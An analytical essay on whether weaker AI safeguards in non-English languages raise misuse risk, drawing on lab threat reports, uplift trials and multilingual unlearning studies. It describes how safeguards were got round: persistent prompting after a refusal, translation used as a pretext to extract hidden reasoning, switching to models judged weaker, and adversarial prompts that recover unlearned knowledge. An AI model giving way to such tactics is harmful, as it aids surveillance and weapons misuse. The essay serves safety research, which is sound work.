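In its September report, Anthropic does not attribute any help with hacking, weapons or biology to weaker safeguards in another language. In the closest case, accounts linked to Chinese police and state security bodies used Claude to monitor petitioners, activists and dissidents. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it gave guidance that named ten citizens as targets for "control". In a related case, it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

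Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly in these cases. The material was in Chinese, so weaker protection in that language is one possible explanation. The users' persistence is another, and so is role-play, since a manual written by one of the bureaus included a prompt asking Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. We can't separate these explanations without the same conversations in English.

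OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) provides some contrary evidence. It describes two groups of accounts that prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, largely to produce social media comments in English. One group asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, and ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. The other asked ChatGPT to propose a system for monitoring public opinion online, and it gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it for surveillance. Safeguards evidently stop some political abuse when prompts are in Chinese. Since the requests and models differed from those in Anthropic's case, the two reports can't be combined to estimate how often safeguards work.

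One other part of Anthropic's report does describe attackers using language as a tool. It covers distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. In one campaign, attackers used translation as a pretext to extract Claude's normally hidden reasoning. They were trying to copy the model, and they exploited how it handled a translation task rather than weak protection in a particular language.

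The same part of the report has the clearest example of people choosing a model for its weak safeguards. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because its safeguards got in the way. They then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The developer of the biology platform similarly sent refused requests to a competitor.

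These cases fit the argument that multilingual gaps add little catastrophic risk. Anthropic describes attackers responding to refusals by rewording the request, dividing the work, opening new accounts or changing models. It doesn't describe anyone translating a refused request about hacking or biology into another language. That may be because these attackers had easier options, or because neither they nor the investigators paid close attention to language.

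### Translation as the service

In several cases, attackers who faced a language barrier used a model to translate. OpenAI describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who posed as lawyers and American officials and offered to recover money for victims of earlier frauds. They most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims, and sometimes asked for replies in "American English". The scammers may have taken thousands of dollars from individual victims, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

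A second Cambodian operation, which ran romance scams against Indonesian men, used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. In a campaign to defend an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, users who mostly prompted in Russian had ChatGPT translate articles into Argentinian Spanish. Some of the campaign's articles appeared on Argentinian news sites.

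In the most serious example, from Anthropic's report, a China-based operation tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria. The operator worked in Chinese and didn't know Arabic. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and checked, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, whether the messages were convincing. The operator kept up conversations with potential recruits over several days, although Anthropic doesn't report that any of them agreed to help. Claude declined several of the worst requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

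In this case, both the prompting language and the benefit are known. The benefit came from Claude's ability in Arabic, not from weak safeguards in Chinese, and an English-speaking agent with no Arabic could have asked for the same translations. Most of the individual messages would look harmless to a classifier in any language, because the danger lay in who was sending them and why. To prevent this kind of misuse, a provider has to recognise the purpose of a whole conversation.

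OpenAI's later reports also cover influence operations. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes accounts that promoted a fake think tank, apparently to small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that the Russian operators set up a sham research centre whose Latin American employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Such campaigns can do political damage, but they are little evidence of whether people seeking weapons benefit from a language gap.

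### Who gets caught and who gets published

The lack of a clear case means less because threat reports don't cover a representative sample of attackers. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It might therefore leave out a simple incident in which someone translated a refused request and got an answer.

Labs can also only report on attackers they detect, and some detection methods depend on language. The chikungunya investigation began when a classifier blocked a request. If the same request had been in another language and the classifier had missed it, Anthropic might never have investigated the platform. Weak safeguards in a language could therefore make misuse both easier and less likely to be detected.

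The size of this effect depends on how much worse detection is in low-resource languages. Suppose that 1,000 malicious accounts use English and 100 use low-resource languages. If a lab detects half of each group and picks 20 detected accounts at random to write about, it has about a 15% chance of publishing no case in a low-resource language. If it detects half of the English accounts but only a tenth of the others, that chance rises to about 67%, and readers could learn very little from the absence of such a case. These figures are invented, and labs don't choose cases at random, but any tendency to overlook some languages would make cases in those languages less likely to appear in reports.

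AI companies can also catch attackers without reading their messages. A tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to an operation in Kenya. Internet connections shared with accounts Anthropic had already banned helped expose the reseller in the poxvirus case. Anthropic also found a network that mass-produced fake news in Bengali, which shows that some activity in low-resource languages does get detected.

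Still, the languages that appear most often in the two companies' reports are Chinese, Russian, French and Persian. This is partly because the companies don't allow access from places such as China and Iran, so people there have to disguise their location, which is a warning sign. Even if no one has exploited a gap in Chinese, someone may have exploited one in a low-resource language such as Hausa.

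Threat reports also miss most of what people do with models they run themselves, because no provider sees those prompts, whatever the language. According to OpenAI, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports described running Chinese open-weight models on local computers. The developer of the electronic warfare software also ran a private model alongside Claude.

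### What 832 banned accounts could reveal

A larger set of cases would be less affected by which memorable stories a lab chooses to publish. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

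Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the threat from the person (including intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection), 35 for how far the model could enable the harm, and 30 for actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The person's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28). This supports the idea that dangerous users of AI need not be experts, which makes it less safe to assume that they all read English.

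Guru and colleagues don't break down the results by language. They also selected only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. But their dataset shows that a lab can score hundreds of attackers consistently and publish the totals without identifying anyone. Including the language of each request would be a small addition.

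A breakdown by language would not be enough, however. If 15% of malicious accounts used Persian, compared with 5% of all accounts, the cause could be weak safeguards in Persian, many attackers in Iran, or closer monitoring of Iranian accounts. To identify the cause, the lab would also need to know how the safeguards responded.

### Data that would settle the question

A lab could begin by taking real harmful requests that its model answered in other languages, having fluent speakers translate them into English, and running both versions several times on the same model with the same safeguards. If, for example, the model had answered 500 such requests in Persian and also answered 450 of them in English, the safety gap could account for at most about 50 of the answers, or 10%. This test would detect cases where attackers benefited from a gap without knowing about it. It would need to cover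 whole conversations, since attackers often divide their work across several requests, and to report hacking and biology separately from fraud.

To find people who switch languages on purpose, the lab could examine what users do after a refusal. It could publish how often they reword the request, split it up, move to a weaker model or change languages, and how often each works. It should compare the success rate for changing languages with the rate for repeating the request unchanged. If 35% of refused requests succeed in a new language and 20% succeed when repeated, the switch appears to add 15 percentage points. Some of that could be due to persistence, so the lab should compare users who had made a similar number of attempts.

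Those results would cover only the accounts that the lab had found, but the lab could use outside tips to estimate how many it misses. Suppose that tips lead it to 40 malicious accounts in English, and its classifiers had already flagged 30 of them. The classifiers' detection rate in English is then about 75%. If tips lead to 20 accounts in low-resource languages and the classifiers had flagged only five, the rate is about 25%. If the classifiers had flagged 600 malicious accounts in English and 30 in low-resource languages in total, the lab could estimate the true numbers as 800 and 120. The low-resource share would rise from about 5% to 13%.

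This estimate assumes that outsiders and classifiers find accounts independently. If both tend to notice the same careless people, detection will look better than it is. There may also be too few tips to make an estimate for any single language, so labs might have to pool their data or group languages by how much text exists in them. Grouping would also avoid publishing detection rates for individual languages, which would show attackers which language to choose. Labs could share the detailed results with other labs and government institutes instead.

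If a lab checked all 832 accounts and found no one who had relied on a language gap, the true share among similar accounts would probably be below 0.4%. If the lab also detected misuse at about the same rate in every language, the result would be good evidence that hackers on its service had found other routes easier. It would be weaker evidence about biology, where there are far fewer known cases and a single success could matter much more.

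## What a model adds for an attacker who cannot read English

The best reply to the "just use English" argument is that some would-be attackers can't use English sources at all, as the operators' use of chatbots as interpreters suggests. A model can translate a textbook chapter for them, explain what they don't understand and answer follow-up questions, all in their own language.

A model with equally good safeguards in every language would still translate a page on routine laboratory technique for an attacker, because the request would look like a student's homework, which such requests usually are. This kind of help is therefore a reason to worry about AI and weapons, but a weaker reason to spend money on multilingual safeguards.

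### Uplift from translation and uplift from weak safeguards

Suppose 20% of English readers who attempt a harmful technical task succeed without a model, and 30% succeed with one. Among people who can't read English, 12% succeed without the model and 28% succeed with it. Suppose also that the model's safeguards are equally strong in both groups' languages. The uplift is 10 percentage points for English readers and 16 for people who can't read English, and the extra 6 points come from lowering the language barrier.

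If the safeguards are weaker in the non-readers' language, they might also get some answers that the model would have refused in English. If this raised their success rate to 31%, their uplift would rise to 19 points. Only 3 of those points would come from the safety gap, so a lab that closed the gap completely would still leave 16.

A larger uplift doesn't make attackers who can't read English more dangerous than those who can, because with equal safeguards they still succeed slightly less often, and there may be fewer of them. If 1,000 English readers and 100 non-readers attempted the task, the model would add 100 successes among the English readers and 16 among the non-readers.

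The two kinds of uplift also differ in what a safety classifier can examine. It has English text to check when someone pastes in an English paper and asks for a Hausa translation, but only Hausa when someone asks a question in Hausa and the model answers from what it already knows. Good screening in English should therefore catch some dangerous translation requests, whatever language the user speaks. It won't stop people from translating harmless background material, which is probably most of what a beginner needs.

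### What the attacker could do without the model

The non-readers' 12% success rate assumes that they have only sources in their own language. Many would also have free machine translation, which can turn an English web page into readable text in seconds. The better that translation is, the less the model adds:

| Person | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
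| English reader | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Non-reader with local-language sources only | 12% | 28% | 16 points |
| Non-reader who also has a mediocre translation tool | 15% | 28% | 13 points |
| Non-reader who also has a good translation tool | 18% | 28% | 10 points |

With a good translation tool, an attacker who cannot read English gains no more from the model than one who can. With the model, this attacker succeeds 28% of the time in all three cases, so the danger is the same in each. But when the tool is good, the model is responsible for less of that danger, so a lab could prevent less of it by restricting the model.

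The baseline also depends on the language. A Japanese or Russian speaker has university textbooks and technical forums to consult, while a Hausa speaker has far fewer. This is why the Frontier Model Forum wants uplift studies to use web searches and reference material in the language being tested.

Unlike a translation tool, a chatbot can suggest what to read, which matters because, according to Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025), English dominates most peer-reviewed journals and international conferences. It can also explain why an attempt failed. But English-speaking beginners need explanations too, so much of this help counts toward the 10 points that both groups gain, and only part of it toward the non-readers' extra 6.

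A bilingual helper can both translate and explain, and may know the attacker's circumstances better than any chatbot. But the helper might go to the police. A privately run model removes that risk, and a cautious attacker might care more about that than about translation quality.

### What human uplift trials have measured

There is no known uplift trial with people who can't read English. Existing trials measured how much models helped beginners in general, and most used models from 2025 or earlier.

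*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory, run in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the model group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks.

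The trial therefore found no clear uplift, but with so few successes it could have missed a fairly large one. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants needed enough English to follow written technical and safety instructions. That requirement is sensible in a laboratory, but it means the result provides little evidence about people who lack that English. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A viewer can copy a hand movement without understanding the narration, so video may already lower the language barrier for practical skills.

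Newer models would probably help more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. In one task examined closely, 60 members of the model group got as far as requesting materials, and 31 of them then began the practical work with a plan that could not have succeeded, however good their manual skills. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that the 2025 models made, and they handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement could matter most to people who write in poor English, though the reanalysis did not test this.

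Even 2025 models helped novices greatly on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so people who learn to use models better could gain even more. The trial did not compare speakers of different languages.

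Some other trials are weaker evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five with ChatGPT and one of the five without it finished a routine procedure on the first attempt. After a second attempt and some expert help, four with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. Ten people are too few to show whether the model made the difference.

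In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of researchers play attackers and write plans on paper. Experts rated the plans and found no significant difference between teams with and without the models available in summer 2023. The teams could use only English-language sources, so the study couldn't show whether a model would have helped them with foreign-language literature.

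Anthropic has also run a small trial. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The summary doesn't list the languages the participants spoke.

A trial with people who cannot read English would need a harmless task, instructions written by native speakers of the participants' language, and a control group with local-language sources and free translation tools. Researchers would have to decide which tools count as ordinary translation, since some translation tools are language models. If they banned every AI tool from the control group, they would overstate what a chatbot adds.

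Such a trial is feasible if it only tests whether a model helps non-readers. With about 95 non-readers in each of two groups, and the success rates in the first example, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the 16-point uplift at the usual level of statistical significance. Those groups would be slightly larger than the Massachusetts trial's groups of 76 and 77. Showing that non-readers gain 6 points more than English readers would take about 1,500 people in each of four groups.

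Measuring partial progress could reduce these numbers. In the Massachusetts trial, the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, even though it was no more likely to complete the core tasks.

### How extremists have used AI translation

Extremists use AI to translate, but in the known cases they mostly do so to spread their own propaganda. *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025) describes an Islamic State supporter who used Whisper, a free OpenAI model for speech recognition, to add English subtitles to an Arabic recording of one of the group's editorials. The Middle East Institute describes an earlier case, from 2023, in which a supporter used AI to turn an Arabic speech into Arabic, Indonesian and English text. The news agency UNB reports that, according to SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremists, Islamic State has also used AI to translate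 messages quickly into several languages.

In these cases, the material was translated from the extremists' own language to reach a wider audience. An attacker who can't read English needs the opposite, such as technical English translated into Arabic. None of these sources describes anyone doing that for a weapon. However, researchers would be much more likely to notice translated propaganda, which is meant to be public, than translation for private study.

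Whisper is another reason why refusing to translate would be a weak defence, since anyone can get it free and it handles nearly 100 languages. According to Bolpagni, it is less accurate with less common languages and very specialised topics. Both limitations would affect someone studying technical material in a low-resource language, although users can reduce them by training the model further.

Experts disagree about how much AI helps terrorists with anything beyond propaganda. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (CTC Sentinel, May 2026), Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin find that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient, but they see only limited evidence that it makes terrorists significantly more capable. They expect that chemical or biological weapons would still take a great deal of skill. They also note that only 13% of people in Chad, and fewer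 than 20% in Mozambique, were using the internet in 2025. Both countries face severe terrorist threats and neither has English as an official language, but many people there who can't read English also can't easily reach a chatbot.

Stronger evidence of practical use appeared in July. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of Islamic State had trained Boko Haram militants in person. Peter Bergen summarises the study in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, in the September 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, and notes that none of this work involved weapons of mass destruction.

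Bergen doesn't mention which languages the militants used with AI. Hausa is widely spoken in northern Nigeria, but English is the country's official language, so they could have used either. Interviews like these could help fill the gap left by the trials if researchers asked which language people wrote in, whether they had tried English, and who translated for them before they had AI.

People who plan complex attacks may be less likely to face a language barrier than the average recruit. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks between 1993 and 2005. More than half had attended university, and all the masterminds had degrees. A degree is only a rough sign that someone reads English, but science and engineering students in many countries have to use at least some English material.

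### Language in earlier weapons programmes

Al-Qaeda, then based in Afghanistan, used foreign literature without the help of AI when it tried to develop a biological weapon. According to Pita and Gunaratna's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, two of the group's leaders started the programme in 1999 after studying Western biomedical books. One of them, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that he had read most of one book. He also sent his colleague a list of further references, including articles in *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

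English evidently didn't stop al-Qaeda from finding or reading the literature, but al-Zawahiri still concluded that finding a specialist was "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" forward. The group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who travelled to Europe to gather information and materials, and later a Malaysian with a science degree from a California university. The microbiologist complained that he had too little money and couldn't obtain what he needed. The US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 then forced the group to abandon its laboratory.

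Al-Qaeda wanted a specialist for expertise and access, and the one it found could also read English. If a model could replace some of that expertise, it would help groups whether or not they read English. This is a serious concern, but better refusals in Arabic or Urdu would address only part of it.

A language barrier can also help an attacker when the people who hold sensitive documents need someone to translate them. In late 1974, a Dutch enrichment company asked Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, to translate designs for advanced centrifuges from German into Dutch. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says the task gave him unsupervised access to them for 16 days. According to *The Khan Affair (1972-1979)* (2021), his employers also let him take documents home to translate, and his wife did some of the work. Khan denied at the time that he had passed them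 to Pakistan.

The designs were secret, and the translation job mattered mainly because it gave Khan access to them. A model can't provide a document it has never been given. But a group that had stolen such a document could now translate it without finding a bilingual helper it trusted, which would help a group that reads only English as much as any other.

A model could also help attackers use public technical literature in Russian, Chinese or German that they can't read, and trials restricted to English sources can't measure this. Researchers could start by giving people who read only English a harmless task for which the best instructions exist only in Japanese. One group would use a chatbot and the other a free translation tool.

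The possibility also gives labs a reason to test their classifiers in other languages even if every attacker writes in English. Someone might ask in English for a translation of a dangerous Russian passage. A classifier that judged only the English instruction would treat this as an ordinary translation request. To catch the request, the classifier would have to assess the Russian text or check the English translation before the user received it.

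## Whether deleted dangerous knowledge survives in other languages

Refusal training and classifiers are meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge. Developers can also try to remove that knowledge or keep the model from learning it in the first place. If that worked completely, weak refusals in Swahili would matter much less, because the model would have little dangerous knowledge to reveal. But researchers develop and test most removal methods in English, so a model that can no longer answer a question in English might still answer it in another language.

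### Two ways to remove knowledge

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer gives access to chosen knowledge. Developers prepare a "forget set" about the unwanted topic and a "retain set" of things the model should still know, then train the model further on both. One common method, GradDiff, makes the right answers in the forget set less likely while reinforcing those in the retain set. SimNPO also penalises the unwanted answers, with a technique adapted from training models to prefer one answer over another. RMU redirects the internal representations that the forget set produces in the model.

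*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both RMU and a widely used test of whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge. According to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, the test has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

Data filtering removes dangerous documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text. They used another model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 biology documents. If a training document contained at least two of these terms, a classifier checked whether it was about the unwanted topics. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total.

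The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions related to biological weapons. A few hundred steps of further training can usually undo unlearning, but the filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of training on relevant biology text.

Unlearning and filtering could each leave dangerous knowledge in another language. Unlearning in English works in Hindi only if the model's knowledge in the two languages is closely connected, and a filter must be able to recognise dangerous documents written in Hindi.

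### How far languages share a fact

Models only partly share facts between languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) studied this with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only if researchers train it on these facts. After learning the facts in English, one model scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the authors that researchers would later train it to forget, but only 10 to 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

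The model often had the fact but couldn't express it in the other language. When Xiang and colleagues asked in German and told the model to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points, compared with 27 to 30 points for the other three languages. Their analysis of the model's layers, the successive stages in which it processes text, suggests this happens because the early and middle layers represent a question similarly in every language, while the later layers produce the answer in a particular one.

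Unlearning mostly changed the models' later layers and left much of the knowledge in place. With access to the parameters, Xiang and colleagues restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in one model and 90% in another, without teaching the models the facts again.

Unlearning also transferred better from English to Turkish than from Turkish to English. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish could barely answer in English, yet unlearning them in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. When the model had learned them in English, unlearning in Turkish lowered its English score by only about 16 points. English may therefore be a better language to unlearn in than a model's English test scores suggest.

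### Testing what remains in 173 other languages

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues tested the same problem on a much larger scale in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026). Their benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them with little digital text. They taught three small open-weight models facts in one of 27 languages, made the models unlearn some of those facts in the same language, and then tested them in the other 173 combinations. They stopped each unlearning run once the model had lost about 95% of what it had gained in the original language, so that no method could look better just by running longer.

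To measure what remained, they compared three versions of each model: one that had learned all the facts (FT), one after unlearning (U), and one that had learned everything except the facts to be forgotten (O). For each version they calculated *p*, the average probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Residual access is:

R = (p_U − p_O) ÷ (p_FT − p_O)

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.85 before unlearning and 0.25 afterwards, and a model that never learned the fact would give it 0.05. Then R = (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, so a quarter of the access remains. An R of 0 means the model behaves as if it had never learned the fact, and an R of 1 means unlearning had no effect. The formula subtracts p_O (0.05 here) because even a model that never learned the fact gives the right answer some probability.

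The three methods performed almost equally well in the language used for unlearning, but very differently elsewhere:

| Method | Access removed in the language used for unlearning | Average access removed in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
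| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |

A developer who tested RMU only in English would conclude that it had worked perfectly. The languages in which the deleted knowledge remained most accessible included some with a great deal of digital text, so testing only low-resource languages would not be enough either.

GradDiff's lead is partly misleading. An average removal of 110.5% means the right answers became less likely than in a model that had never learned them. A method can do this by damaging the model's general ability in a language, which is a poor way to remove knowledge.

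When Skow and colleagues translated only the question and kept the answer in the original language, all three methods removed at least 91% of the access. The larger gaps appeared when the answer was translated too. This fits the finding that unlearning acts mainly on the layers that produce text in a particular language.

Unlearning a fact in one script can fail to remove it in another, even within the same language. In one example, the model unlearned a fact through Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.54 to almost zero, but for the same question in the usual Hindi script, it only fell from 0.98 to 0.96.

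A model can have a high R and still reveal little. Suppose that teaching the model a fact raises the probability of the right answer in some language from 0.05 to 0.15, and unlearning lowers it to 0.125. R is 0.75, although the right answer was never very likely. Cases like this may be common, because the facts had become reasonably accessible in only about half of the other languages before unlearning. A useful test would report both R, which a developer can use to judge how well the unlearning carried over, and the remaining probability, which is what matters to an attacker.

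### When the model learned the fact in many languages

Skow and colleagues compared methods using facts that the models had learned in a single language. A model trained on much of the web has probably encountered important scientific facts in several languages. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation by teaching a model real facts about recent events in ten languages, then having it unlearn them in one.

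When a model was made to forget facts in one language, it mostly forgot them in the other nine languages too. Before unlearning, the model's answers had an average overlap of 0.77 with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards, the overlap in the other nine languages was between 0.04 and 0.16 for the six methods tested. A model that had never learned the facts scored 0.21.

However, the model also lost related knowledge. For each fact to be forgotten, Shao and colleagues chose a similar one to keep, such as a detail about a different hurricane in the same season. In the language used for unlearning, four of the six methods left the model's knowledge of these similar facts almost intact. In the other languages, the model's score on them fell from 0.76 to 0.43 or lower. A developer who unlearned dangerous virology in English and tested only in English could therefore miss serious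 damage to the model's knowledge of legitimate virology in Arabic or Thai.

### Choosing a few languages to unlearn in

Unlearning in every language removes more of the knowledge, but it also damages the model. In Skow and colleagues' experiments with six languages, models still fully revealed the facts in 55.3% of answers after unlearning only in English. Unlearning in all six cut this to 13.7%, but the share of gibberish rose from 3.1% to 16.9%. For dangerous topics, a developer would also have to translate the forget set into every language, which costs money and creates more copies of sensitive text.

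Skow and colleagues propose COVER, a method for choosing a few languages in which unlearning should carry over to the rest. It compares how the model represents harmless questions in every language. If the model represents a Spanish question much more like its French translation than like any other French question, unlearning in Spanish will probably also affect French. The difference between those two similarities is the margin for that pair of languages.

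For each language that a candidate set leaves out, COVER finds the highest margin with any language in the set, then averages these margins. Suppose that a developer can unlearn in two of three languages and wants to cover French and Nepali. The margins in this invented example are:

| Language used for unlearning | Margin with French | Margin with Nepali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
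| English | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Hindi | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

Spanish and English have the best individual averages, but together they cover Nepali badly and average only 0.45. Spanish and Hindi average 0.65 because each covers a language the other misses. The full version of COVER also accounts for how unevenly a set covers the other languages, and it learns the weight of each factor from the results of earlier unlearning runs.

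In the main tests, COVER chose three of six languages. Its choices reduced residual access in the remaining languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average of all possible sets of three, but roughly 27% to 45% of the original access in those languages remained. On real news articles, the improvement was at most about 6%. COVER makes better use of a limited budget, but a lab couldn't rely on it to remove instructions for making a weapon.

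The best language for unlearning may also depend on the language in which the model learned the information. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, trained a model on real news in English and fake news in one of nine languages. When the fake news was in a language other than English, unlearning it in English removed 90% of the fake claims from English answers, but the reduction stalled at about 55% for answers in the original language. Unlearning in both languages eliminated nearly all the fake claims in every language tested.

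Adding more languages didn't always help. When Lu and Koehn unlearned the fake news in 20 languages other than English and the original language, fake claims became 30% more common in English answers. But Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found that unlearning in several languages improved forgetting in every language they held out. The two studies used different methods and facts, and Lizzo and Heck often included English in the unlearning. Developers of real models have the added problem of rarely knowing which languages a model learned a dangerous fact from.

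Better models and methods may narrow the gap. Lizzo and Heck found that most unlearning methods failed outside the language they were applied in, but results improved with newer generations of the same models. Their own method, which removes the part of the model's parameters most closely tied to the unwanted facts, worked best across languages.

### Translated questions against adversarial English ones

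An attacker might not need another language to recover deleted knowledge. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught a small model about TOFU's invented authors, then applied four unlearning methods to 40 of the questions about them. To recover the answers, they translated the questions into seven languages and asked them plainly, and separately had another model write and refine adversarial English prompts.

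Only 33 of 1,116 answers to the translated questions, or 2.95%, revealed the unlearned information. The adversarial English prompts succeeded 87.5% of the time before unlearning and 72.8% to 84.3% of the time afterward, depending on the unlearning method, so unlearning gave little protection against them.

This supports the view that attackers can just use English. Against these models, an attacker would have gained far more from rewording the questions in English than from translating them. However, the comparison favours English because only the English prompts were adversarial, and the attacking model could revise those that failed and try again. Gupta and colleagues partly acknowledge this by warning that the two rates aren't directly equivalent.

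The two tests also used different definitions of success. An AI judge scored the English answers, and a person who checked ten of its decisions agreed with seven. A translated question counted as a leak if the wording of the answer overlapped enough with a reference answer. If the references were in English, a correct answer in Japanese would share almost no words with them and would not count. German had the highest rate (10%) and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all had zero, which is consistent with this problem.

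There is also no result for the translated questions before unlearning. Experiments by Xiang and colleagues suggest that a model may barely be able to answer in other languages even before unlearning. Suppose the model revealed the answers to 4% of the translated questions at first, and to 3% after unlearning. The leak rate would look low, but three-quarters of the original access would remain. This is one way Gupta and colleagues' low leak rate and Skow and colleagues' high residual access could both be right.

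For a fair comparison, researchers would ask the model plain and adversarial questions in each language, with the same number of attempts, before and after unlearning. If adversarial questions worked much better in Hindi than in English, the language gap would help an attacker even if plain Hindi questions revealed almost nothing.

### What an English filter may miss

Data filtering could fail in a different way, by missing dangerous documents in other languages. The first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter looks for terms such as "pathogen". A keyword in Latin letters would not match the Russian word, so a Russian document could enter the training data without reaching the classifier. The filter might also discard harmless foreign text. One randomly chosen example of removed text consists of English-to-French translation exercises about vector graphics and drought monitoring. The experiments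 don't compare languages, so they don't show how often either error occurs.

Lu and Koehn designed their training data to imitate the output of a filter that removes harmful text in English but misses it in another language. The fake claims in the missed documents spread to other languages, but not equally. When the documents were in Hausa, the claims appeared in answers to 82 of 100 questions in Hausa, but at most 11 of 100 in any other language. When the documents were in languages such as German and Russian, the claims often appeared in answers to more than 40 of 100 questions in other widely used languages.

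A filter that misses Russian or Chinese documents is probably more dangerous than one that misses Hausa documents. More technical literature exists in Russian and Chinese, and the model is more likely to repeat what it learned from those languages when someone asks in English. An attacker could benefit from the gap without using another language or knowing that the gap exists.

The experiment may overstate this effect. Lu and Koehn fine-tuned an existing model and used 20 versions of each fake story. If a dangerous procedure appeared only once in a vast collection of training text, a model might not learn it at all. Lu and Koehn also assumed, rather than measured, that filters fail more often outside English.

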